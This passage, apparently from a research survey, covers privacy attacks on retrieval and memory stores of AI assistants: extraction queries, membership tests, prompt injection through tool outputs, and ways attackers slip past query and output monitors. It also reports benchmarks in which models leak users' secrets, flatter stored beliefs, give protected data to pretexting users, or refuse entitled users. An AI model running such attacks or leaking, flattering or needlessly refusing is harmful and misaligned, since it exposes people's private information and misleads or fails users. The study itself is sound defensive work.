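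None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Attacks that demand the text would probably succeed less often against models that better resist malicious commands. That resistance would help less against RAGCrawler, because its questions give a model no reason to refuse.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

In a *membership test*, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular document is in the store. The attacker already has the document, or knows enough of it to ask specific questions. The answer can still be sensitive. If Hanna's referral letter is in the store of a cancer clinic's assistant, she is probably a patient there.

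Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test whether a particular document is in an assistant's retrieval store. They have a language model write 30 questions, mostly yes-or-no, that are hard to answer without the document, and count how many the assistant answers correctly. If the count exceeds a threshold, they conclude that the document is in the store. They set the threshold using similar documents that they know are not in the store.

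At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected about twice as many of the stored documents as earlier methods did, and it cost less than two cents per document. Two detectors flagged 1.2% and 5.0% of its questions. For each of the six earlier attacks the researchers examined, at least one of these detectors flagged most of the queries.

If someone tests 1,000 letters and 10 of them are in the store, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will give about 10 false alarms and at most 10 correct detections. The test also works poorly when the model can answer the questions from general knowledge, which Naseh and colleagues found it often could.

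### One user's requests in another user's answer

Some agents also keep a store of past requests and the solutions they found. When a new request arrives, the program fetches a few similar ones as examples for the model to imitate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examines what happens if all users share this store. In its attack, MEXTRA, an attacker asks the agent to return the old requests instead of doing the new task.

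The experiments tested two agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops online. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 200 stored requests. With 30 attack prompts, MEXTRA recovered 50 requests (25%) from the health-records agent and 26 (13%) from the shopping agent. The attacker had no direct access to the stored requests and knew only what each agent was for.

An agent that acts by clicking and searching has no obvious way to recite text, so MEXTRA also specifies where the agent should put the old requests, such as in the shop's search field. Without this instruction, the attack recovered only 6 requests from the shopping agent.

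MEXTRA was limited mainly because its prompts kept fetching the same records. Each of the 30 prompts to the health-records agent could fetch four records, for a total of 120, but together they fetched only 55 different ones, of which 50 leaked. An attacker who knows how the agent compares requests can vary the prompts more effectively. With 50 prompts, using this knowledge raised the number of different records the shopping agent fetched from 35 to 84, though not all of them leaked.

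Larger stores leaked more records but a smaller share. The health-records agent leaked 31 of 50 stored requests and 59 of 500.

A shared store is more exposed than a per-user one because the agent searches everyone's records. Anyone allowed to use the agent can ask something similar to another person's request, and the agent is designed to retrieve that request and put it in the context. The people who wrote the requests may not know that they would be used as examples for other users. If the store strictly separated users, the same attack would return only the attacker's own requests. The MEXTRA paper acknowledges that its agents had no separation by user or session, so its results don't show that one ChatGPT user can read another's memories.

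Giving each user a separate memory doesn't stop an attacker who gets inside the user's own session. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls a tool that the agent calls. The tool's output plants a command that stays in the conversation, and later outputs steer the search towards parts of the memory that the attacker hasn't seen. The attack extracted 47% of the records when it could be triggered 20 times and 80% when there was no limit. The requests pass the permission check because they come from the rightful owner's session. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was similar in that an outsider's email could trigger requests made with the user's permissions.

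### Permissions, rate limits and monitoring

In the extraction experiments on document stores, every query could search the whole store, so the experiments measure how much an authorised user can copy, not how often a permission system fails. *Securing the Agent* (2026) examines how often permissions fail, using three simulated departments with 100 documents each. It counts a leak whenever a user's query returns at least one passage from another department. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes another simulated company, where three departments had separate systems and no attack prompt obtained another department's data. That result is expected if the other departments' documents never enter the context.

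Rate limits would slow the attacks. At 50 queries a day, RAGCrawler's 1,000 questions would take 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts could ask them all in one day. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) shows that attackers can also combine information from several accounts when the program adds random noise to its ranking of passages to hide whether a document is present. If the noise limits leakage to ε per account, n cooperating accounts can together reach leakage proportional to √n × ε, or about ten times as much for 100 accounts as for one.

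Monitoring queries one at a time catches little when they look normal. A detector that judged the intent of each question flagged 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. Yao and colleagues suggest analysing a user's whole query history instead, but they didn't test this. AdvGuard, which defends against system prompt extraction by linking similar messages, would probably work poorly against these attacks, because RAGCrawler and SNAPRAG both try to make each query different from the previous ones.

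Another option is to monitor the output. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) places random marker tokens in the retrieved passages and raises an alarm if the model starts to write them. The paper reports strong protection against existing extraction attacks, with almost no effect on ordinary answers. However, the method can miss a paraphrase, which may contain no markers. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a simpler filter that blocked all copying of 20 tokens or more from Qwen3-8B's context. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with three queries.

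## Benchmarks of assistants with persistent memory

Even without an attacker, an assistant that writes emails and summaries can disclose private information by misjudging what a recipient should know. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, the first widely used test of whether language models respect contextual integrity. In the first two of its four tiers, a model rates how sensitive ten types of information are, and whether 98 flows of information, such as a doctor collecting health data to treat a patient, would meet people's expectations. The third tier has 270 short stories in which someone has confided a secret to a friend, who later has a reason to tell a third person. The model writes what the friend should say. In the fourth tier, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a fourth person, such as a health problem or a surprise party,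 along with something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person then joins, and the model summarises the meeting for everyone who attended.

GPT-4's ratings of the ten information types correlated strongly with people's (0.86), but its behaviour in the stories barely correlated with their judgments (0.10). Human reviewers preferred keeping the secret in 261 of the 270 stories. In ten attempts per story, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in 22% of the stories and ChatGPT in 93%, although the prompt told both models to consider privacy norms. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly about sharing the secret, it wrongly approved only 4% of the time, so it could state the norm but often didn't follow it when writing.

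In the meeting test, 39% of GPT-4's summaries and 57% of ChatGPT's contained the secret. Telling the models to reason step by step raised these rates to 40% and 61%. The test has only 20 transcripts, its exact text search misses paraphrased secrets, and the models are three years old. But later researchers kept the basic design, in which a model must include some facts and leave out others while doing an ordinary task.

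### What memory adds

Each ConfAIde scenario contains one piece of information that the characters make clear is secret. A memory store may hold hundreds of facts with no such warning, and whether an answer should include one depends on the task. For example, a user's hospital appointment belongs in a message to their health insurer but not in one to their landlord.

A model has to decide whether to mention each stored fact in each task, so the number of decisions grows quickly. With 147 facts and 46 tasks, about the size of a typical profile in the next benchmark, it has to make more than 6,700 decisions.

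### One profile, many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) contains ten profiles of invented people, each with an average of 147 attributes from areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. The model receives all of a profile's attributes and writes messages for tasks like applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The researchers couldn't have people label every combination of attribute and task, so they had GPT-5 label them while playing three types of person, from a "privacy fundamentalist" to someone unconcerned about privacy. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. For an average task, this left about 7 attributes to share and 84 to withhold, with the other 56 unscored.

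They measure two things:

- *Violation* is the share of a person's attributes that the model reveals at least once in a task where they don't belong, counting every such task and five messages per task.
- *Completeness* is the share of necessary attributes that the model includes, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
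| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Qwen's 69% is the share of attributes it revealed at least once where they should have been withheld, not the share of messages that contained a leak or the share of the profile revealed in each message. An average attribute has to stay out of about 26 tasks, or some 130 messages. If every message carried the same independent risk of revealing it, a risk of 0.9% per message would be enough to reach Qwen's figure and 0.2% to reach GPT-5's. The true average risk is probably higher, because some attributes leak more easily than others. Even a 0.2% risk amounts to roughly one misplaced fact in every five messages, because each message has 84 attributes to withhold. One message disclosed a change in blood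 pressure medication to a financial aid office, and another disclosed the size of a withheld bonus to an emergency room.

GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one message per task. With five messages per task, it reached 25.1%. The rate would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had revealed the same attributes in every message, and would have risen to about 40% (1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵) if leaks had been independent across messages. The actual rate lies between the two, so some attributes leak repeatedly and others only occasionally. A user who finds no leaks in one draft therefore can't assume that the next draft will have none.

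Violations also rose as the researchers added inappropriate attributes to the memory while keeping the necessary ones constant. An assistant may therefore disclose more inappropriate information the longer someone uses it, even if the model stays the same.

Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 three prompts, ranging from one that demanded every necessary detail to one that put privacy first and asked for the absolute minimum. Whenever violations fell, completeness fell too. They conclude that models respond to privacy instructions by sharing everything or nothing, but this exaggerates a gradual trade-off in one model. Their explanation is that cautious wording makes the model say less overall without helping it choose between facts. GPT-5 was already good at identifying the relevant area of life, but an instruction to protect privacy doesn't specify which financial facts a financial aid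 office needs. In messages to such an office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones at least once.

A prompt can sometimes make a model more selective. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the CIMemories data to study how models apply stored preferences, such as a taste for jokes or the nickname "Rambo", when writing formal letters. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited the letter and 86% of those that didn't. When the prompt told it to apply only suitable preferences, it applied 85% of the suitable ones and 13% of the others. Recognizing that a bank doesn't want jokes is probably easier than deciding which details of someone's debts it needs. Training may help with the harder task. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training reduced a small Qwen model's violation rate on CIMemories from about 26%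 to below 5%.

### Memories in answers to the user

Memory also affects answers that only the user reads. PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests for two such effects. In *cross-domain leakage*, a memory from one part of the user's life influences an answer about an unrelated part. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, the model agrees with a stored belief or flatters the user's self-image when the question calls for an objective answer. The benchmark has 200 samples for each effect, plus 100 control samples in which a good answer requires a memory.

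The researchers used a search program to find difficult samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three models answered, and a judge model scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The program then developed the most damaging samples further. The researchers checked the best samples on three other models and reviewed all 500 by hand. Each sample has 4 to 16 memories. A judge scores each of a model's three replies from 1 to 5, and the model fails a leakage or sycophancy sample if any reply scores 3 or more.

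Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% and 59%, but it failed to properly use a needed memory in 23% of the control samples. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the control samples, but its failure rates were 18% for leakage and 88% for sycophancy.

Leakage failures became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers swapped memories between samples, so the failures depend on particular combinations of memory and question. Because the search selected samples that cause failures, the failure rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Pulipaka and colleagues consider their sycophancy samples close to the real risk, which is hard to reconcile with having selected them for causing failures.

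*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memory itself causes these effects, because it compares the same models with and without memory. It contains 1,700 questions for 20 users. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. Its score for resisting factual errors fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

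Selecting memories more strictly reduces leakage but also removes useful ones. In PersistBench, including only memories above a high similarity threshold cut average leakage from 50% to 0% but raised failures on the control samples from 20% to 97%. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all memories but sorted them under headings such as "health" and "finance". The best version lowered leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average without making the models less helpful, but sycophancy stayed at about 95%.

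Neither effect breaches confidentiality unless someone else reads the answer, such as the recipient of an email. Sycophancy is closer to Datta's concern with how information is used, because a stored belief can distort advice without appearing in it.

### What a hotel request gives away

In the benchmarks above, a leak mostly means that a fact or preference appears in the text. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a recipient can infer. Suppose a travel coordinator asks an employee about a conference hotel, and the employee's assistant has records of the employee's diabetes. The assistant asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It doesn't mention diabetes, but the coordinator can easily guess. The assistant could have asked only whether the room has a refrigerator.

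The researchers combined ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes (including pregnancy, gout, religion and financial distress) and ten routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. After they removed implausible combinations such as pregnant men, 950 instances remained. Each person has 27 ordinary memories and three that point to the sensitive attribute. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays an "honest but curious" recipient, who doesn't try to extract anything but may draw conclusions from what they read. It sees only the reply and makes at most three guesses about the sender's private attributes. The researchers don't score cases in which the task requires the assistant to accommodate the attribute.

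Some guesses would be right without any leak, and the researchers subtract these, much as the advantage in the guessing game subtracts false alarms. They repeat every task with the same person's memories minus the three sensitive ones, and calculate

inferential leakage = share guessed with the sensitive memories − share guessed without them.

In both conditions, a case counts if at least one of five replies leads to a correct guess. The first three columns of figures below are for a prompt with an instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

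| Model | Attribute stated | Inferred, one guess | Inferred, three guesses | Inferred, three guesses, without the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

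The first three of these late-2026 models almost never named the attribute, and they met more than 90% of the tasks' requirements, so they didn't achieve this by refusing to help. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's one-guess rate was 25% at low effort, 21% at medium and 24% at high. Removing the attribute's name from the stored records didn't help either (20.6% compared with 21.0%), because a record that lists insulin and glucose monitors still suggests diabetes.

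The gap between the first two columns depends partly on how the researchers defined stating an attribute. They counted a reply as stating it only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetic" or "Jewish". A reply saying that the user is carrying insulin or keeps kosher counts as inference, though most people would say it reveals the attribute outright. The rates also assume five replies, whereas a coordinator normally gets one, and a recipient with three guesses doesn't know which of them is right. The prompt also told the models to use the memories to accommodate the user's needs, which encouraged them to volunteer details such as the low-sugar breakfast.

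The recipient needs only general knowledge, whereas the decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained needed thousands of examples to detect memories from CIMemories profiles in routine answers.

### Facts combined across sessions

Filtering out sensitive memories can't work if no single memory is sensitive. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code for booking it in another. A public directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. Together, the sessions reveal that the user will attend counselling there on that date. The assistant can combine these details for other people, perhaps while writing a message about something else, whereas the listeners in Gavison's story about the priest combined two harmless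 remarks themselves.

The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases in which a user's sessions, only when combined, link the user to a service, a place and a date. Three models checked each case. All three had to agree that no single session revealed this link, and at least two had to find it in the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order, stored what they were designed to store, and returned up to five items for a later task that didn't require the link. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers, with instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

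| What the model received | Cases disclosed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 0% |
| Items from LangMem | 5.9% |
| Items from MemoryBank | 8.7% |
| Items from Mem0 or SimpleMem | 9.4% each |
| Items from MemGPT | 11.1% |
| Items from A-Mem | 13.9% |
| The full history | 22.9% |

The answers disclosed less with the memory systems than with the full history, partly because the systems had lost information. LangMem's items contained the service, place and date in only 60% of trials. When all three were present, the answers disclosed the relation 13.8% of the time, almost as often as with A-Mem (14.4%). When the researchers gave the model SimpleMem's entire store instead of five items, the disclosure rate rose from 9.4% to 17.7%.

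Memory systems can also lead to disclosures that don't occur when the model has the full history. With A-Mem, the model disclosed information in 40 cases, including 15 in which it had kept the information confidential when it had the full history. Some of these 15 may be due to chance, since answers vary between attempts, but a system that rewrites and links notes could plausibly make a connection easier to see.

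Weakening the links between records reduced disclosure. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced shared names and identifiers so that the records no longer clearly concerned the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A check for sensitive values alone would have found no difference between the two versions. However, the model also became less helpful and refused more often on tasks that needed the content of the records.

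The main reason for caution is that the answering model has only 9 billion parameters and completed just 14% to 20% of the tasks by the benchmark's criteria. A stronger model would be better at connecting the facts but might also be better at recognising when to withhold the result. The researchers tried seven models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. The larger Gemma model disclosed less than the smaller one. None of the models was close to the frontier, so the rates can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude.

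### Invented people, model judges and disputed norms

All these benchmarks use invented people, which protects real users and lets researchers control exactly what is in the memory. But CIMemories gives every person three dramatic events, such as an affair or a promotion, with up to seven attributes per event in each of nine areas. Hannoon and colleagues did not use CIMemories for their own tests because its memories depend so heavily on one another. They also point out that PersistBench's small sets of memories may understate the difficulty of managing hundreds of memories.

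Except for MemJoin and OP-Bench, the benchmarks in this section also give the model ready-made text, whereas real products select what to store. Research cited in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that users had asked for only 4% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. *FORGETMENOT* tested real products with invented users. In a small experiment, Gemini sent the stored attribute being tested to an email recipient in 31.9% of its responses, though the prompts were partly designed to cause this.

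Most of the scores come from model judges, whose errors distort low rates the most. In BenchPreS, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 89% of 300 outputs. If a judge with that accuracy had the same error rate on positive and negative cases, it would report a rate of 19% for a model whose true rate was 10%. PersistBench's six human reviewers ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the judge, which supports the judge's comparisons between models but not its percentages. MemJoin uses a majority vote of three judges, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't systematically checked the answers against human judgements.

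Even a reliable judge can apply a questionable rule. The judge in CIMemories counts an attribute as revealed only if the message states its entire value, so "my medication has changed" isn't a leak if the memory also gives the dose and date. This lowers both the violation rate and completeness, and may be one reason no model scored above 60% on completeness.

The norms are harder to check than the judging, because people disagree about them. Mireshghallah and colleagues, who created ConfAIde, wrote that they didn't intend to be the arbiter of what people should reveal. CIMemories scores only cases on which all the people simulated by GPT-5 agreed, which excludes more than a third of the attributes in an average task. The excluded cases are probably the ones where a real assistant would most need guidance. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it was scored against its own judgments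 of what is appropriate.

InferPriv counts every correct inference as a violation, but some people with diabetes would gladly let a hotel know about their condition to get a suitable breakfast. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a benchmark that records whether the user has consented to the use of private information in each task that requires it. The other benchmarks mostly leave the user's wishes unstated.

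### Why the rates can't be ranked

MemJoin and CIMemories count different things and treat repeated attempts differently, so MemJoin's lower percentages don't show that combining facts is a smaller risk than the leaks in CIMemories.

| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | Attempts | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, meeting summaries | The summary contains the exact secret | Average of ten | 39% (GPT-4), 57% (ChatGPT) |
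| CIMemories | The attribute's full value appears where it doesn't belong | Any of five, in any task | 15–69% |
| PersistBench, leakage | An unrelated memory clearly influences the answer | Any of three | 4–91% |
| InferPriv, privacy prompt | A recipient guesses the attribute, after subtracting the control | Any of five | 16–37% |
| MemJoin, six memory systems | The answer links the user to service, place and date | At least two of three | 6–14% |

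How a benchmark counts repeated attempts can by itself double the reported leak rate. In the same set of ConfAIde outputs, GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries, but did so at least once in ten attempts for 80% of the meetings.

Results for a single model vary just as much across benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B revealed 44% of attributes in CIMemories, failed 18% of PersistBench's leakage samples and 82% of its sycophancy samples, and applied 58% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable, especially between runs that differ in only one respect, such as the InferPriv runs with and without the sensitive memories.

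## Benchmarks with several people in one conversation

In most memory benchmarks, the assistant writes to one recipient, such as a bank or a travel coordinator. In a group chat, everyone sees the reply, so the assistant has to leave out anything that even one reader shouldn't learn. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a grid of N recipients and K private facts. For each of the N × K pairs, the assistant has to decide whether that person may learn that fact, and the reply is a leak if it reveals even one fact to someone who shouldn't learn it.

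Suppose a chat contains Hanna's manager, her colleague Joel and a client.

| Fact | Manager may know | Joel may know | Client may know | Suitable for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna is out on Thursday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The project is running late | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hanna has a hospital appointment | Yes | No | No | No |

In private, the assistant could tell the manager all three facts and Joel two of them. In the group, it can say only that Hanna is out on Thursday. If a(i, k) is 1 when person i may learn fact k and 0 otherwise, a fact is suitable for the group only if

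a(1, k) × a(2, k) × … × a(N, k) = 1.

Adding a reader can change this product from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. If a fact had a 90% chance of being suitable for each of nine colleagues, independently, it would be suitable for all nine only 39% of the time. Colleagues usually share norms, so the real chances aren't independent, but the chance that a fact suits everyone would still tend to fall as readers are added.

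The grid applies to three different settings. An assistant may speak for one person in a group, as when Joel asks Hanna's assistant about Thursday. An office assistant may serve Hanna, Joel and their manager, who each have a right to different information. An agent may also deal with a *counterparty*, someone whose interests can conflict with those of the person it represents. If Hanna's agent negotiates her pay with a new employer, the employer would like to know the lowest salary she would accept.

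### One person's assistant in a group chat

MuPPET tests an assistant that speaks for one employee. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its 562 workplace conversations from scenarios that people had prepared. In one, Daniel Hood has told four colleagues separately that a health condition makes weekend shifts difficult, and his assistant has summaries of those talks. At the end of a group chat about staffing, Kathy asks the assistant who can take the weekend shift. A good answer would mention Daniel's limited availability but not his health.

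Ruzzetti and colleagues ran the same conversations in two versions to isolate the effect of the audience. In the private version, the prompt said that only the person asking would see the reply, and a note asked the assistant not to discuss the sensitive matter with that person. In the group version, everyone would see the reply, and the note named the participants who must not learn of the matter. The assistant should have kept the secret in both versions. They also tested group replies without a note.

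| Model | Private reply, with note | Group reply, with note | Group reply, no note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% | 64.9% |

Leakage roughly doubled in the group for the two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 8B leaked less in the group, but probably by chance. The percentages in the paired test fit a sample of about 160 conversations rather than all 562, and at that size its drop amounts to two or three conversations. The increases for the other two models are too large to dismiss as chance. Some of the increase may come from the notes, since a list of names is harder to apply than an instruction about one person, but a real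 assistant in a group would have the same difficulty.

The scoring rule is more debatable. Because the scenarios don't state what the employee wants to share, Ruzzetti and colleagues count any disclosure as a leak. Daniel has already told four people about his health, and at least three of them are in the chat. Telling them again reveals nothing new, though a group reply also reaches colleagues who didn't know. Daniel might want the team to know why he never works weekends. Under contextual integrity, his wishes and what Kathy needs for her planning would both matter, but neither affects the score.

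The rule also makes every entry in Daniel's row of the grid "no". A model that never mentioned anyone's health would get a perfect privacy score, so the main test measures whether a model can keep a secret from a group, not whether it can work out who may know what. The judge model is fairly strict about what counts as disclosure and doesn't count vague hints. It agreed with a human reviewer on 94% to 96% of 103 answers, though all of those answers came from small models.

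### Groups that didn't leak more

In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) found that leakage did not generally increase with the number of people. Their benchmark has over 300 scenarios in which agents act for people with invented profiles. With no privacy instructions, eight models leaked 16% to 30% of private items in group chats, and 21% to 30% when an agent arranged something, such as a birthday dinner, with one other person. Leakage was highest, at 40% to 67%, when a user's own specialised agents worked together, for example when a health agent briefed a social agent about a hike.

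The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Jiang wrote different scenarios for each category, so a group chat differs from a dinner arrangement in more than the number of people. MuPPET changes the audience but keeps the facts and the question the same, so it is better evidence of the audience's effect. AgentSocialBench shows that the kind of interaction can matter more than the audience. Agents competing for something, such as a job, gave away only 8% to 10% of their own user's private items.

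*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) places agents in groups of three to six participants, where they can send messages to everyone or privately. It scores whether agents give the right information to the right recipient through the right channel, and the best model reached only 0.62 out of 1.

In *AgentSocialBench*, explicit privacy rules lowered average leakage from 36% to 33% in two-party settings but raised it from 11% to 13% in multi-party ones. The rules came with acceptable substitutes for private facts, such as "health considerations that limit activity intensity" for a patient undergoing chemotherapy. Agents that would otherwise have said nothing used these phrases, and the judge counted many of them as partial leaks. Wang and Jiang call this the *abstraction paradox*.

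The change of two percentage points is small, and it depends on a judge that penalises wording the prompt had recommended. Outright disclosure fell sharply. Still, if nobody has asked about Hanna's health, an assistant that volunteers "Hanna has some health considerations" tells the team more than one that says nothing.

### One assistant for several users

An assistant that serves a whole team has to know who is asking. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. Chat templates have only one "user" role, so they combined everyone's words into one user message and labeled each part with the speaker's name. The format of the label ("says", a colon or XML tags) made little difference.

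The researchers attribute the difficulty to training as well as format. Developers mostly train models on conversations with one user, and preference training usually reduces what people want to a single score. Models therefore get little practice serving two people who want different things and may see different information.

In the access-control scenario, the assistant guards a resource such as a salary database. The prompt lists the authorised users by name and tells the model to give them the full content and refuse everybody else. Simulated users then make requests over as many as ten rounds. In most conditions, some of them claim false authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. There are 216 scenarios and two scores:

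- *Privacy* is the share of unauthorised users who receive neither the protected content nor a statement granting them access.
- *Utility* is the share of authorised users who receive the exact content.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2% | 94.8% |
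| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 97.5% |

The median privacy score across all 26 models was 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave the content to the wrong person, but four in ten authorised requests failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the content to nearly everyone entitled to it, but leaked it to an unauthorised person in 36% of episodes. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both privacy and authorised requests.

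Privacy scores usually fell as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 98.6% to 77.8%. Most of the decline came in the first six rounds. GPT-5.2 never leaked, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by less than a percentage point. A test with one question per user would have made Sonnet 4.5 look almost as safe as those two models.

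In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request for the contents of a vault. The user then gave a pretext, and the model disclosed a secret session ID while stating that direct access to the vault was prohibited. It apparently applied the rule to the vault but not to the information inside.

Yang and colleagues also removed the other speakers and repeated the same episodes with four of the models.

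| Model | Privacy in a group | Privacy with one speaker | Utility in a group | Utility with one speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 94.0% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

Three of the four models leaked more when the attacker was alone with them, perhaps because requests from legitimate users in a group draw a model's attention to the policy. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more in a group. All four served authorised users better one at a time. GPT-5.2's perfect privacy score in groups seems to reflect a tendency to refuse everyone more often, since with a single speaker it answered almost every authorised user and leaked in 32% of the attack episodes.

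The Muses-Bench result doesn't contradict MuPPET, which varies the number of readers. Muses-Bench varies the number of people making requests, and the assistant answers each of them separately. Each disclosure is worse when more people read it, but adding requesters can make a model either more or less likely to reveal confidential information.

### A memory that several people share

Muses-Bench keeps its list of authorised users fixed, whereas people in a real office change roles, delegate tasks and withdraw things they have said. *GateMem* (2026) tests an assistant whose memory many people write to and query, in medical, office, education and household settings. Its 91 episodes average 223 turns and 13 people. At 2,218 points in these episodes, an identified person asks a question. Each question tests whether the assistant does one of three things: give an entitled person the current answer,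 withhold protected information, or treat deleted information as gone.

The office results below compare two ways of supplying the memory. "Full history" puts everything said so far into the context. "Policy retrieval" fetches selected passages, with details of the requester and the access rules.

| Model | Memory | Correct answers to entitled users | Access violations | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
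| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Policy retrieval | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full history | 90.3% | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Policy retrieval | 79.9% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Full history | 88.3% | 69.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Policy retrieval | 69.5% | 44.4% | 55.4% |

Policy retrieval reduced access violations for all three models, but it also meant that more users who were entitled to an answer didn't get a correct one. It didn't reliably help with forgetting. Specialised memory systems such as Mem0 and A-Mem did no better overall, because organising memories well doesn't determine who may see them.

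GPT-5.4's violation rate of a third of access tests somewhat overstates how often it disclosed information. The assistant has to label each response as an answer, a redacted answer, a refusal or a lack of memory, and the wrong label counts as a violation even if the text reveals nothing. A response labelled as redacted can also disclose protected information. When a relative of a patient called Ortega asked whether the patient was the one "with dermatology" or the one with the chart for a sexually transmitted infection, A-Mem labelled its response as redacted but named the infection chart.

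The number of people doesn't explain the results by itself. Office episodes have the most participants, almost 18 on average, and GPT-5.4 with the full history did worst there. But it had fewer violations in medical episodes with 15 people (10.4%) than in household episodes with 10 (16.8%).

*GateMem* breaks down GPT-4o mini's errors by type in its medical episodes. The model often failed when a question invited an inference, mixed up two patients or came from a clinician not assigned to the case. Direct requests from outsiders weren't the main cause of failure. Yes-or-no questions were effective at recovering deleted facts, because an assistant that answers "yes" to a guess confirms the fact.

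### An agent facing the other side

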